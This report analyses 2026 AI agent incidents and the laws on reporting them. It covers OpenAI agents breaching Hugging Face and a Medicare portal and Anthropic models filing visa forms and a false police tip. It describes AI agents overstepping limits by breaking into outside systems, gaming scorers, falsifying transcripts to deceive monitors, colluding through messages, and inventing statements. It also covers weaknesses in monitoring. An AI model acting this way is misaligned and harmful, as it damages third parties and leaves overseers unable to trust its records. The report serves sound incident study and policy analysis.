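The three researchers had six days to analyze more than a thousand transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. That was too much to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 5% of the agents in the attack had also used. OpenAI did not pay the researchers but gave them free use of its models, which they estimated was worth about $400,000.

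Wijk and colleagues openly reported problems with the model's work. The model missed a large amount of data in one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had written a harmless-looking description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the model's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

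Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM-5.2, a non-OpenAI model that it could run on its own computers. The company had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. OpenAI removed similar filters for the METR and Redwood team. A second analysis by another company's model could have shown which findings depended on the choice of model, though it would not have caught every error.

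#### Three views of the arrangement

The researchers called the exercise "an excellent precedent" and thanked OpenAI's staff for being open with them. They also disclosed a conflict that outsiders could not have seen in the results. They worried that a harsh study might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and admitted that this had affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

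Critics objected to the small team, the narrow date range and the use of a model that had taken part in the attack. Some argued against calling the study independent, because OpenAI could remove material and refuse access next time. One wanted OpenAI to give investigators the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, with a law to compel companies if necessary. Most of these critics blamed OpenAI's terms rather than the researchers' work.

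OpenAI called the researchers' study a "third-party assessment" in July and an "independent investigation" in August. It also said the findings had informed its own report. The researchers did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims, so their study does not verify it.

"Third-party assessment" is the more accurate term. The researchers reached conclusions that OpenAI had not, particularly about motive, and they described the limits of their evidence in detail. But OpenAI chose the period they studied, supplied the records and decided what confidential material they could publish. The study is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it provides very little evidence of how OpenAI handled the warnings.

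### Why a transcript is not enough

The researchers found that agents had falsified parts of more than 7% of the transcripts in the study. The examples they found were small tests and easy to spot. They could not rule out having missed more skilful falsification, which would be harder to detect.

OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs shown to its scorers and monitors. This seems to conflict with the false entries that the researchers found in transcripts supplied by OpenAI, though the two statements may refer to different records or different kinds of tampering. Neither report settles the question, so an investigator would need to know which of OpenAI's logs an agent could alter.

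Many transcripts were also missing some activity, usually a small amount. They did not give the time of each action, so the researchers had to estimate the times from clues such as dates that agents had seen while working.

Amazon has not published the transcript from the Kiro outage, but the Hugging Face case shows that a transcript alone cannot establish the cause of a failure. A transcript may show a harmless command when the agent actually ran a different one. An investigator who trusted it might blame the deployer's settings for the model's own behavior.

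Investigators need a record that the agent could not change to check a transcript against, such as network logs kept on a separate system or the victim's own logs. Some evidence in this case matched. Hugging Face reported cutting off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access at that time.

The researchers found no sign that the agents had manipulated their written reasoning to deceive the scorer, apparently because the agents did not expect the scorer to read it. In that respect, the reasoning may have been more reliable than the record of the agents' actions. Future models could start manipulating their reasoning if they learn that investigators rely on it.

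### The causes, and who controlled them

OpenAI described the incident as the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Elsewhere in its report it also described weaknesses in its safeguards and monitoring. The causes fall into three groups:

| Group | Cause | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Agents had learned to cheat and to contact one another without permission | OpenAI, through training |
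| Model behaviour | Agents rarely gave up, and adopted goals from one another | OpenAI, through training |
| Test design | Some tasks may have been impossible | ExploitGym's designers, who created them, and OpenAI, which used them |
| Test design | OpenAI gave agents very large budgets for reasoning and turned off safeguards | OpenAI |
| Test design | Agents shared a software service that had unknown flaws | OpenAI, which set it up, and JFrog, which makes the software |
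| Missing monitoring | OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on coding work, not research tests | OpenAI |
| Missing monitoring | Staff saw warnings, but the leaders handling the July outage did not understand them | OpenAI |

OpenAI had at least partial control over every cause of the breach. Hugging Face was responsible for flaws in its own systems, which it has since fixed. The attack had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day.

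OpenAI had partial control over the models' behaviour. When it reviewed past training after the incident, it found that cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. In some cases, training had rewarded the cheating. OpenAI did not intend to teach the models to cheat, but it chose the tasks and rewards, and better monitoring might have revealed the trend before July.

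The evidence that difficult tasks contributed is strong. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. This doesn't prove that all 198 were impossible, but OpenAI used the ExploitGym benchmark even though its designers had estimated, according to Wijk and colleagues, that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible.

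The effect of the research model's particular training is harder to judge. About 95% of the agents in the attack used that model, but this does not show that it was more likely to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had launched 19 times as many agents with the research model as with Sol, the two would have been equally likely to attack. The published reports do not include the number of agents that used each model, so outsiders cannot calculate the rates. MAUDE has the same weakness when it lists failures without the number of devices in use.

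OpenAI tested the effect of the missing safeguards. In preliminary experiments, its models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its commercial products. This suggests that the test settings mattered a great deal. The finding is also convenient for OpenAI, which sells those products, as "user error" was for Amazon. No outsider has published a check of the finding.

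OpenAI also claimed that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied this incident closely and improved its review methods to find the same kinds of behaviour. A fairer test would use a kind of failure that the monitor's designers had not seen.

Still, OpenAI was more candid than Amazon about causes. It acknowledged that its models had behaved badly and that its own staff had missed warnings, and did not treat one as an excuse for the other. To measure how much each cause contributed, someone would have to repeat the test with one condition changed at a time, for example by removing the unsolved tasks or restoring the safeguards, and only OpenAI can do that with the main model.

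## The Medicare portal breach and other disclosures by AI companies

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, but Australia's security agencies missed it when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026. OpenAI found the break-in that August, after the Hugging Face breach led it to search its older records for other organisations that its agents had affected.

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes totals for health spending and drug subsidies. It is operated by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an experimental model, which it never meant to release, to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed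 to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before turning to the Medicare portal. OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), that the agent found a way to run commands on the server, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own.

The government said the agent had not accessed personal information. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive", according to Fortune's *Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says OpenAI took too long* (2026).

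### Where the 92 days went

In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach after a senator requested them. The dates below are Australian and come mostly from Information Age's timeline of those documents. The agent got into the portal early on 19 June. It was still 18 June in the United States, which probably explains why Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the earlier date.

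| Interval in 2026 | Days | What happened | Whose delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | OpenAI |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not notified Services Australia | OpenAI |
| 10 to 11 September | 1 | OpenAI's email sat unread in a public inbox | Both |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 | Services Australia checked that the flaw was real | Government |
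| 15 to 19 September | 4 | The news had not reached the Prime Minister's office or the national cyber security coordinator | Government |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | Senior officials knew, but the public did not | Both |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days that passed before the Prime Minister's office knew of the breach, and the government was responsible for eight. Both were responsible for the remaining day, because OpenAI chose the inbox and Services Australia checked it only once a day.

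The first 54 days look like a failure of monitoring rather than honesty. OpenAI found the breach during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". But the documents show only that its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, so someone may have noticed it earlier.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach. It said it had wanted to finish investigating and then give Australian agencies a detailed account. But in August it could already have sent an email as short as the one it eventually sent, which had five paragraphs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the *Guardian*'s reporting.

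If the US device rule had applied and its 30 days had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have met the deadline with a day to spare. Meeting it would have done little for Services Australia, whose server still had the flaw when its staff tested it in September. Anyone else who found the flaw in the meantime could have used it. The owner of an exposed system needs a warning within days, even if the explanation takes longer.

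Services Australia had set up the inbox to receive tip-offs from the public, so it was a reasonable place to report a security flaw. But OpenAI was also reporting that its own model had broken in, and it had better contacts than a public inbox. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then.

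The government was also slow to respond. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September, 11 days after reading the email. They held a technical briefing that day, and the minister responsible said that until then the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done. Calling OpenAI earlier would probably have helped the government more than spending several days checking the flaw on its own.

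### What OpenAI admitted

OpenAI's email was also wrong about credentials. OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed any credentials, but its statement of 28 September listed them among the things the model had retrieved. The error may have been an honest mistake. It could still have been harmful, because credentials may give access to other systems, and an agency has less reason to change them if it believes nobody has taken them.

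OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Smalley and Greig reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) that the company also accepted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee on 6 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

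OpenAI was candid about the cause. It wrote that its model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take", and said that it had been running the model without the full safeguards of its public products. The portal did have a real weakness, and Marles himself said that the data was not behind "a particularly high fence". OpenAI could have made that weakness the main point, much as Amazon did with the engineer's permissions in the Kiro outage.

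OpenAI's threshold for disclosure is more questionable. Its review found activity on four Australian government websites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's. OpenAI said this case did not meet its criterion for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". The material its agents downloaded from the institute appears to have been public, but the agents had also tried and failed to bypass the institute's access controls. This was a near miss. According to Information Age, the agent that broke into the Medicare portal had just made such an attempt. A criterion based on what an agent obtained will exclude failed attempts, which may be the earliest warning of a successful one.

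Even so, the Medicare email is better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to report than its disclosure about Hugging Face was. Hugging Face was already tracing its attacker. Nobody in Australia was looking for one, so a company that cared only about the harm disclosure could do to it would have been tempted to say nothing. Silence carried some risk, since OpenAI's employees knew about the breach and could have disclosed it. But reporting was risky too, and the government began an inquiry that will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, as well as how Australia's agencies missed the breach.

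OpenAI told the affected agency but not the public, which learned of the breach when Albanese announced it on 24 September. The government may have preferred to announce it before OpenAI did. The released messages show its staff worrying that OpenAI would publish first.

### Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's later reports

Three other disclosures in 2026 show what else can prompt a company to report:

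| Incident | Whom the company told | Time since the event | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | The public | Nearly two months | A newspaper's questions |
| Anthropic's visa applications | The State Department and the White House | 38 to 68 days for 19 applications, at least 130 days for one | Anthropic's own discovery |
| OpenAI's 19 cases | The public, in a series of posts | Several months for most | A new disclosure policy |

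The Gemini incident is the weakest evidence of candour. A company has little chance of keeping an event quiet once a newspaper asks about it, so its answer does not show whether it would have disclosed the event unprompted. Google may have been preparing a report anyway, but this is hard to tell because the newspaper asked first. Amazon's account of the Kiro outage is weak evidence for the same reason.

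Anthropic's disclosure did not depend on a journalist. During testing, one of its models submitted 20 applications for US visas through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that Anthropic discovered this and other incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. Anthropic therefore took months to notice the first application, but at most about two and a half weeks to report it. Nobody processed the applications, and a department official said that the model had not hacked or compromised any system.

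The public heard a day later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of incident but did not name the organisations involved. Anthropic said it withheld the names because they could expose weaknesses in the organisations' systems and because the organisations had asked it to. The first reason makes sense if an agent exploited a software flaw, but it is weaker for a public form that worked as intended. The State Department and the Philadelphia police then identified themselves, so readers learned more from the agencies and the press than from Anthropic's report.

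Both Anthropic's instructions and its model's behavior contributed to the Philadelphia incident. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model filled in a police tip form and claimed to remember someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. Anthropic reported both this gap and the invented witness statement, which a sensible person would not have needed a rule to avoid making.

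The false homicide tip to Philadelphia police was dated 18 July, 83 days before Anthropic's public report. The police had flagged it as spam and never investigated it, but they still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic rated the real-world impact of these incidents as minimal, while the White House called the conduct "unauthorized and fraudulent". Both descriptions can be true, because a fraudulent application does little damage if nobody processes it.

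OpenAI's series of reports grew out of a disclosure framework, which the company promised in early September when it confirmed an incident involving a German wiki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). The framework, introduced later that month, covers cases such as models acting without authorisation, coordinating with each other or evading oversight. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

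Publishing a regular series is better than disclosing failures only when a newspaper asks about them, because the series can include failures that no outsider would have noticed. It also makes disclosure routine, so a single report attracts less attention and does the company less harm. But OpenAI writes the criteria and decides which cases meet them. It published nineteen cases, and outsiders cannot tell how selective it was without knowing how many it considered.

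### Evidence from many incidents

These examples may be unusual, so a larger collection would help. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) called it critical for policymakers to have "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems have done. Painter is the president of METR, which helped study the Hugging Face breach. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* drew on 44 incidents from AI companies that cooperated voluntarily.

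The 44 incidents are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur. They are much less useful for comparing companies, because a company that searches its transcripts carefully and shares what it finds will contribute more incidents than one that does neither, and a company that declines to take part will contribute none. Reports on AI medical devices have the same problem.

Companies' securities filings are a poor place to look for AI failures, whatever the companies' motives for leaving them out. Misleading investors is illegal, but researchers who looked for 307 known AI incidents in such filings identified only four, or 1.3%. This does not show that companies broke the law in the other 303 cases. US securities law has no general requirement to list AI incidents. It generally requires a listed company to disclose material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would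 consider important. The Kiro outage, for example, would hardly matter to someone buying Amazon shares. Private companies usually don't have to file such reports.

Outsiders can also test a public report by reading the confidential version. Anthropic allowed this for its August 2026 risk report, which assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the confidential version for METR. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

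Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is direct evidence that a company's public report can give too favourable an impression even when its overall conclusion holds up. Monitoring also matters for incident reporting because a company cannot report failures it does not detect. In Anthropic's defence, the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes an appendix on monitoring with a section on its limitations, and publishing detailed examples of failures could help someone evade the monitors.

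Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal report, which they did not check against Anthropic's records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. The reviewers said they made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and did not change any of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to be published.

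METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on more evidence than the earlier review, but METR could publish less of it. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review. In return, METR could reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. This is a sensible compromise, because readers at least learn which conclusions they have to take on trust.

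### Incidents that companies have not found

Any count of incidents includes only those that someone has discovered and disclosed. Anthropic's searches of its own records suggest how easily a company can miss one. In July 2026, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found them by using AI to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests.

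That search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while gathering transcripts to share with the outside organization METR, and found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. By the time it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) on 9 September, the incident was about eight months old.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first screened them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

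The second search found all four known incidents and nothing new, which is somewhat reassuring. If the two searches had been independent, comparing their lists would give an estimated total of four. But Anthropic designed the second search after studying those four incidents, so it was presumably good at finding similar ones. Claude also reviewed only about 2% of the transcripts. If an agent did something harmful without leaving the signs that the first stage looked for, Claude would not have seen the transcript.

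Anthropic discovered the visa applications within about three weeks of publishing that result. It regards them as much less severe than the four earlier incidents, so they do not contradict the result of its search. OpenAI's list has also grown. Its statement of 28 September covered four Australian government websites, and by 10 October it had notified Australia of a sixth.

A list compiled by the affected organisations would be a better check, but it would have included almost none of these cases. Services Australia did not notice the intruder. A spam filter caught the false tip to the Philadelphia police, who apparently did not know that an AI had written it. When an agent fills in a public form or uses a flaw nobody knows about, the vendor's transcript may be the only record that identifies the agent.

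## AI reporting laws tested against these incidents

A vendor that holds the only record of a failure can decide whether anyone else hears of it, unless a law requires a report. Such laws are recent. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed its reporting law, SB 53, that September. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

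### What each law requires

The three state laws cover "frontier developers", the companies that train the most powerful models. They define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, pointed out. An event qualifies if:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
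- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured; or
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

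The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 55 applies to companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, which the Act mostly defines by their use, such as hiring or credit scoring. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), providers must report a malfunction under Article 73 if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 uses the same definition of what is reportable.

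| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 | EU Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | Start of 2027 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Originally due August 2026; the Commission proposed a delay |
| Who reports | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Model provider | System provider |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same | Serious incident | Serious incident |
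| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruption |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A state agency | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | National authorities |
| What it must say about cause | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | "Relevant information" and possible corrective measures | The provider must investigate |
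| Independent investigation | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | New York: $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Same as Article 55 |

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) is the source for the state deadlines. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the report California requires must give the nature and date of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. A vendor could report all of this accurately without explaining why its agent failed.

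The EU asks for more, at least from companies that signed its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The code calls for an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. It also sets deadlines for a first report, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission has also published a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Device manufacturers have the same protection in the United States.

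Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities about an incident before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause, which helps preserve evidence. Deployers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, much as US hospitals must report deaths to both the manufacturer and the FDA. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for most systems, and they were apparently not among the rules that took effect in August 2026.

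The maximum penalties differ greatly. Under the earlier formula, reporting is cheaper than concealment only if the chance of discovery is at least C/(C + F), where C is the cost of disclosure and F is the penalty. For a failure that would cost $10 million to disclose, California's $1 million maximum makes reporting cheaper only if discovery is at least 91% likely. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, so a 1.6% chance of discovery would be enough. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum, and neither penalty applies if the law does not require a report.

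### Three incidents under each law

In the table, every law is assumed to have been in force at the time of each incident and to have covered the company involved. The last row applies a rule modelled on the medical device rule, under which a company must report a harmless malfunction if a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm.

| | Kiro outage | Hugging Face breach | Medicare portal breach |
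|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | No report | No, according to California; arguable | No report |
| EU Article 55 | No report | Probably, if cybersecurity breaches count | Possibly, but the model was unreleased |
| EU Article 73 | No report | No report | No report |
| Device-style rule | Depends on whether Kiro malfunctioned | Probably | Probably |

The Kiro outage is the clearest example of an incident that the reporting laws don't cover. Nobody was hurt, no published account suggests that the agent deceived anyone, and the loss of a cost-tracking tool in one region is not serious harm to property. Even if the outage had been much worse, it might have been unclear who had to report it. The state laws put the duty on the company that trained the model, and Amazon launched Kiro with Claude models from Anthropic, which had no evident role in the outage and may not have known about it.

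None of the three systems was doing a job that the EU classes as high-risk, so Article 73 would not have applied.

If the state laws had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have missed both deadlines. Counting from 12 August, when its security team recorded the incident, the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would have fallen on 15 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. But meeting the deadlines would not necessarily have helped Services Australia, because the reports go to state officials, not to the owner of the system the agent broke into.

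### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, Mission Local reported. The office later said SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. In the remarks Mission Local quoted, neither Snow nor the office identified which part of the definition the breach did not meet.

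Since nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, only the provision on deception could have applied. The breach had to meet all three of that provision's conditions.

The first is that the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was uncertain because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The METR and Redwood study has since provided stronger evidence. It found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to make their answers look legitimate to OpenAI's scorer.

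The second condition excludes tests designed to elicit the behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stated that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagreed because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking on a specific task in a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, because the exclusion depends on the behaviour a test was designed to elicit, and nobody has suggested that ExploitGym was designed to elicit deception.

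The third condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. SB 53's definition of that risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, but only if they could contribute to harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. An agent that breaks into one company may be capable of breaking into a hospital or a power company, but the breach alone does not show how likely that is.

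California's view is therefore defensible but not obviously right. Snow also stated it 16 days before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their detailed reports, so he could not have considered the study's evidence of falsified transcripts.

Under the law, a company must judge whether an incident demonstrates greater catastrophic risk before anyone else has examined the incident. Arnold and Llerena objected that reports are meant to produce the information about risk that this judgment requires.

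Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the breach. According to Mission Local, OpenAI has called for a stronger SB 53, although its leaders opposed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047. The governor's office replied to critics that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

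### The EU's inquiry

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. On a strict reading, the breach led to none of the four outcomes that define a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta noted that this guidance is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

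Another dispute is whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Coverage is easier to argue for the Hugging Face breach, because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. The Medicare breach involved only an experimental model.

In October, the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising the Euronews report, said the requests went to OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and to Anthropic over its models' unauthorised access to three organisations. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

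A request for information is an early step, though some reports call this an investigation. The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). If those fail, it can demand documents, obtain access to a model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had 36 people when these powers took effect in August.

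The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's 2 December analysis, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most capable models received extra questions about Article 55. If these were the requests that Virkkunen described, the office judged OpenAI's disclosure two days before the company published its full report. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still considered it unclear whether the law had required OpenAI to report the breach.

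OpenAI's other reports to the EU suggest it reads the duty fairly narrowly. In September the Commission confirmed that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry its agents had targeted in May, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers had made the incident public and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm this, and that the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information. If OpenAI is right, it may have had nothing to report.

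Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cited the Commission as saying that it had. OpenAI may have filed the report after Euractiv first looked into it.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other companies' models, according to Mätzler. These channels could help the office find incidents that a vendor has not reported and check the vendor's account of the incidents it has reported.

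### The case for narrow triggers

The device rule would have required reports of more of these incidents because it bases reporting on what could happen if a malfunction occurred again, while the AI laws mostly base it on what has already happened. In California, a frontier developer that loses control of a model does not have to report it if nobody is hurt and the model has not deceived the developer in the way the law specifies.

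Lawmakers have good reason not to copy the device rule in full. Agents take far more actions than infusion pumps, and many of their errors are trivial. If vendors had to report every time an agent exceeded its instructions, a small state office would receive more reports than it could read. Even the much larger FDA struggles with the volume of device reports.

Writing a report also takes engineers away from containing the failure, and a short deadline may lead them to guess at the cause. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argued that SB 53 leaves room for experimentation by basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms.

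Confidentiality is a third concern. A detailed report may describe a security flaw that others could exploit. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a report may also show what engineers knew and when, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it would help other developers. California has partly dealt with this by exempting the reports from its public records law. From 2027 its emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries. That protects companies, but customers won't be able to tell whose agents failed.

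The volume argument is strongest against requiring long reports about minor errors, but weak against requiring a short notice when an agent breaks into another organisation's computers, which is still rare enough to make international news. Arnold and Llerena similarly argued that a report with only a date and a short description takes little work, so a law can require it for many more kinds of incident. They also suggested that a company could send a brief notice during an emergency and the details later.

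The state laws' current triggers are so narrow that they would have revealed almost nothing about the failures of 2026. Fischer and Presta concluded that no agent breakout so far had clearly met the definition. An incident that kills 50 people would become public without a reporting law. Officials have more to learn from earlier failures that hurt nobody, which companies can most easily keep to themselves.

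California also requires large developers to send its emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could include failures that companies don't have to report separately. However, Arnold and Llerena warned that if an obligation depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have a reason to do fewer or less thorough assessments.

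### The US federal position since October 2026

No federal law generally requires AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, though some broader laws could apply to a particular incident. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states also require companies to notify people whose personal information has been exposed. The state laws would not have covered the Medicare breach if, as the Australian government said, the agent accessed no personal information. The rule for listed companies probably would not have covered it either, because the agency's statistics were unlikely to matter to investors.

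The White House began to press companies for reports in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted visa applications. Its new Super Intelligence Force, named for the administration's term for advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents and remedy any harm. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

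The warning is not a law, and it sets no deadline or fine. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. That meeting started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The task force put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems.

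The next day, three federal agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The practices are for companies that train or test advanced agents, and they include preserving evidence, contacting affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA protects civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

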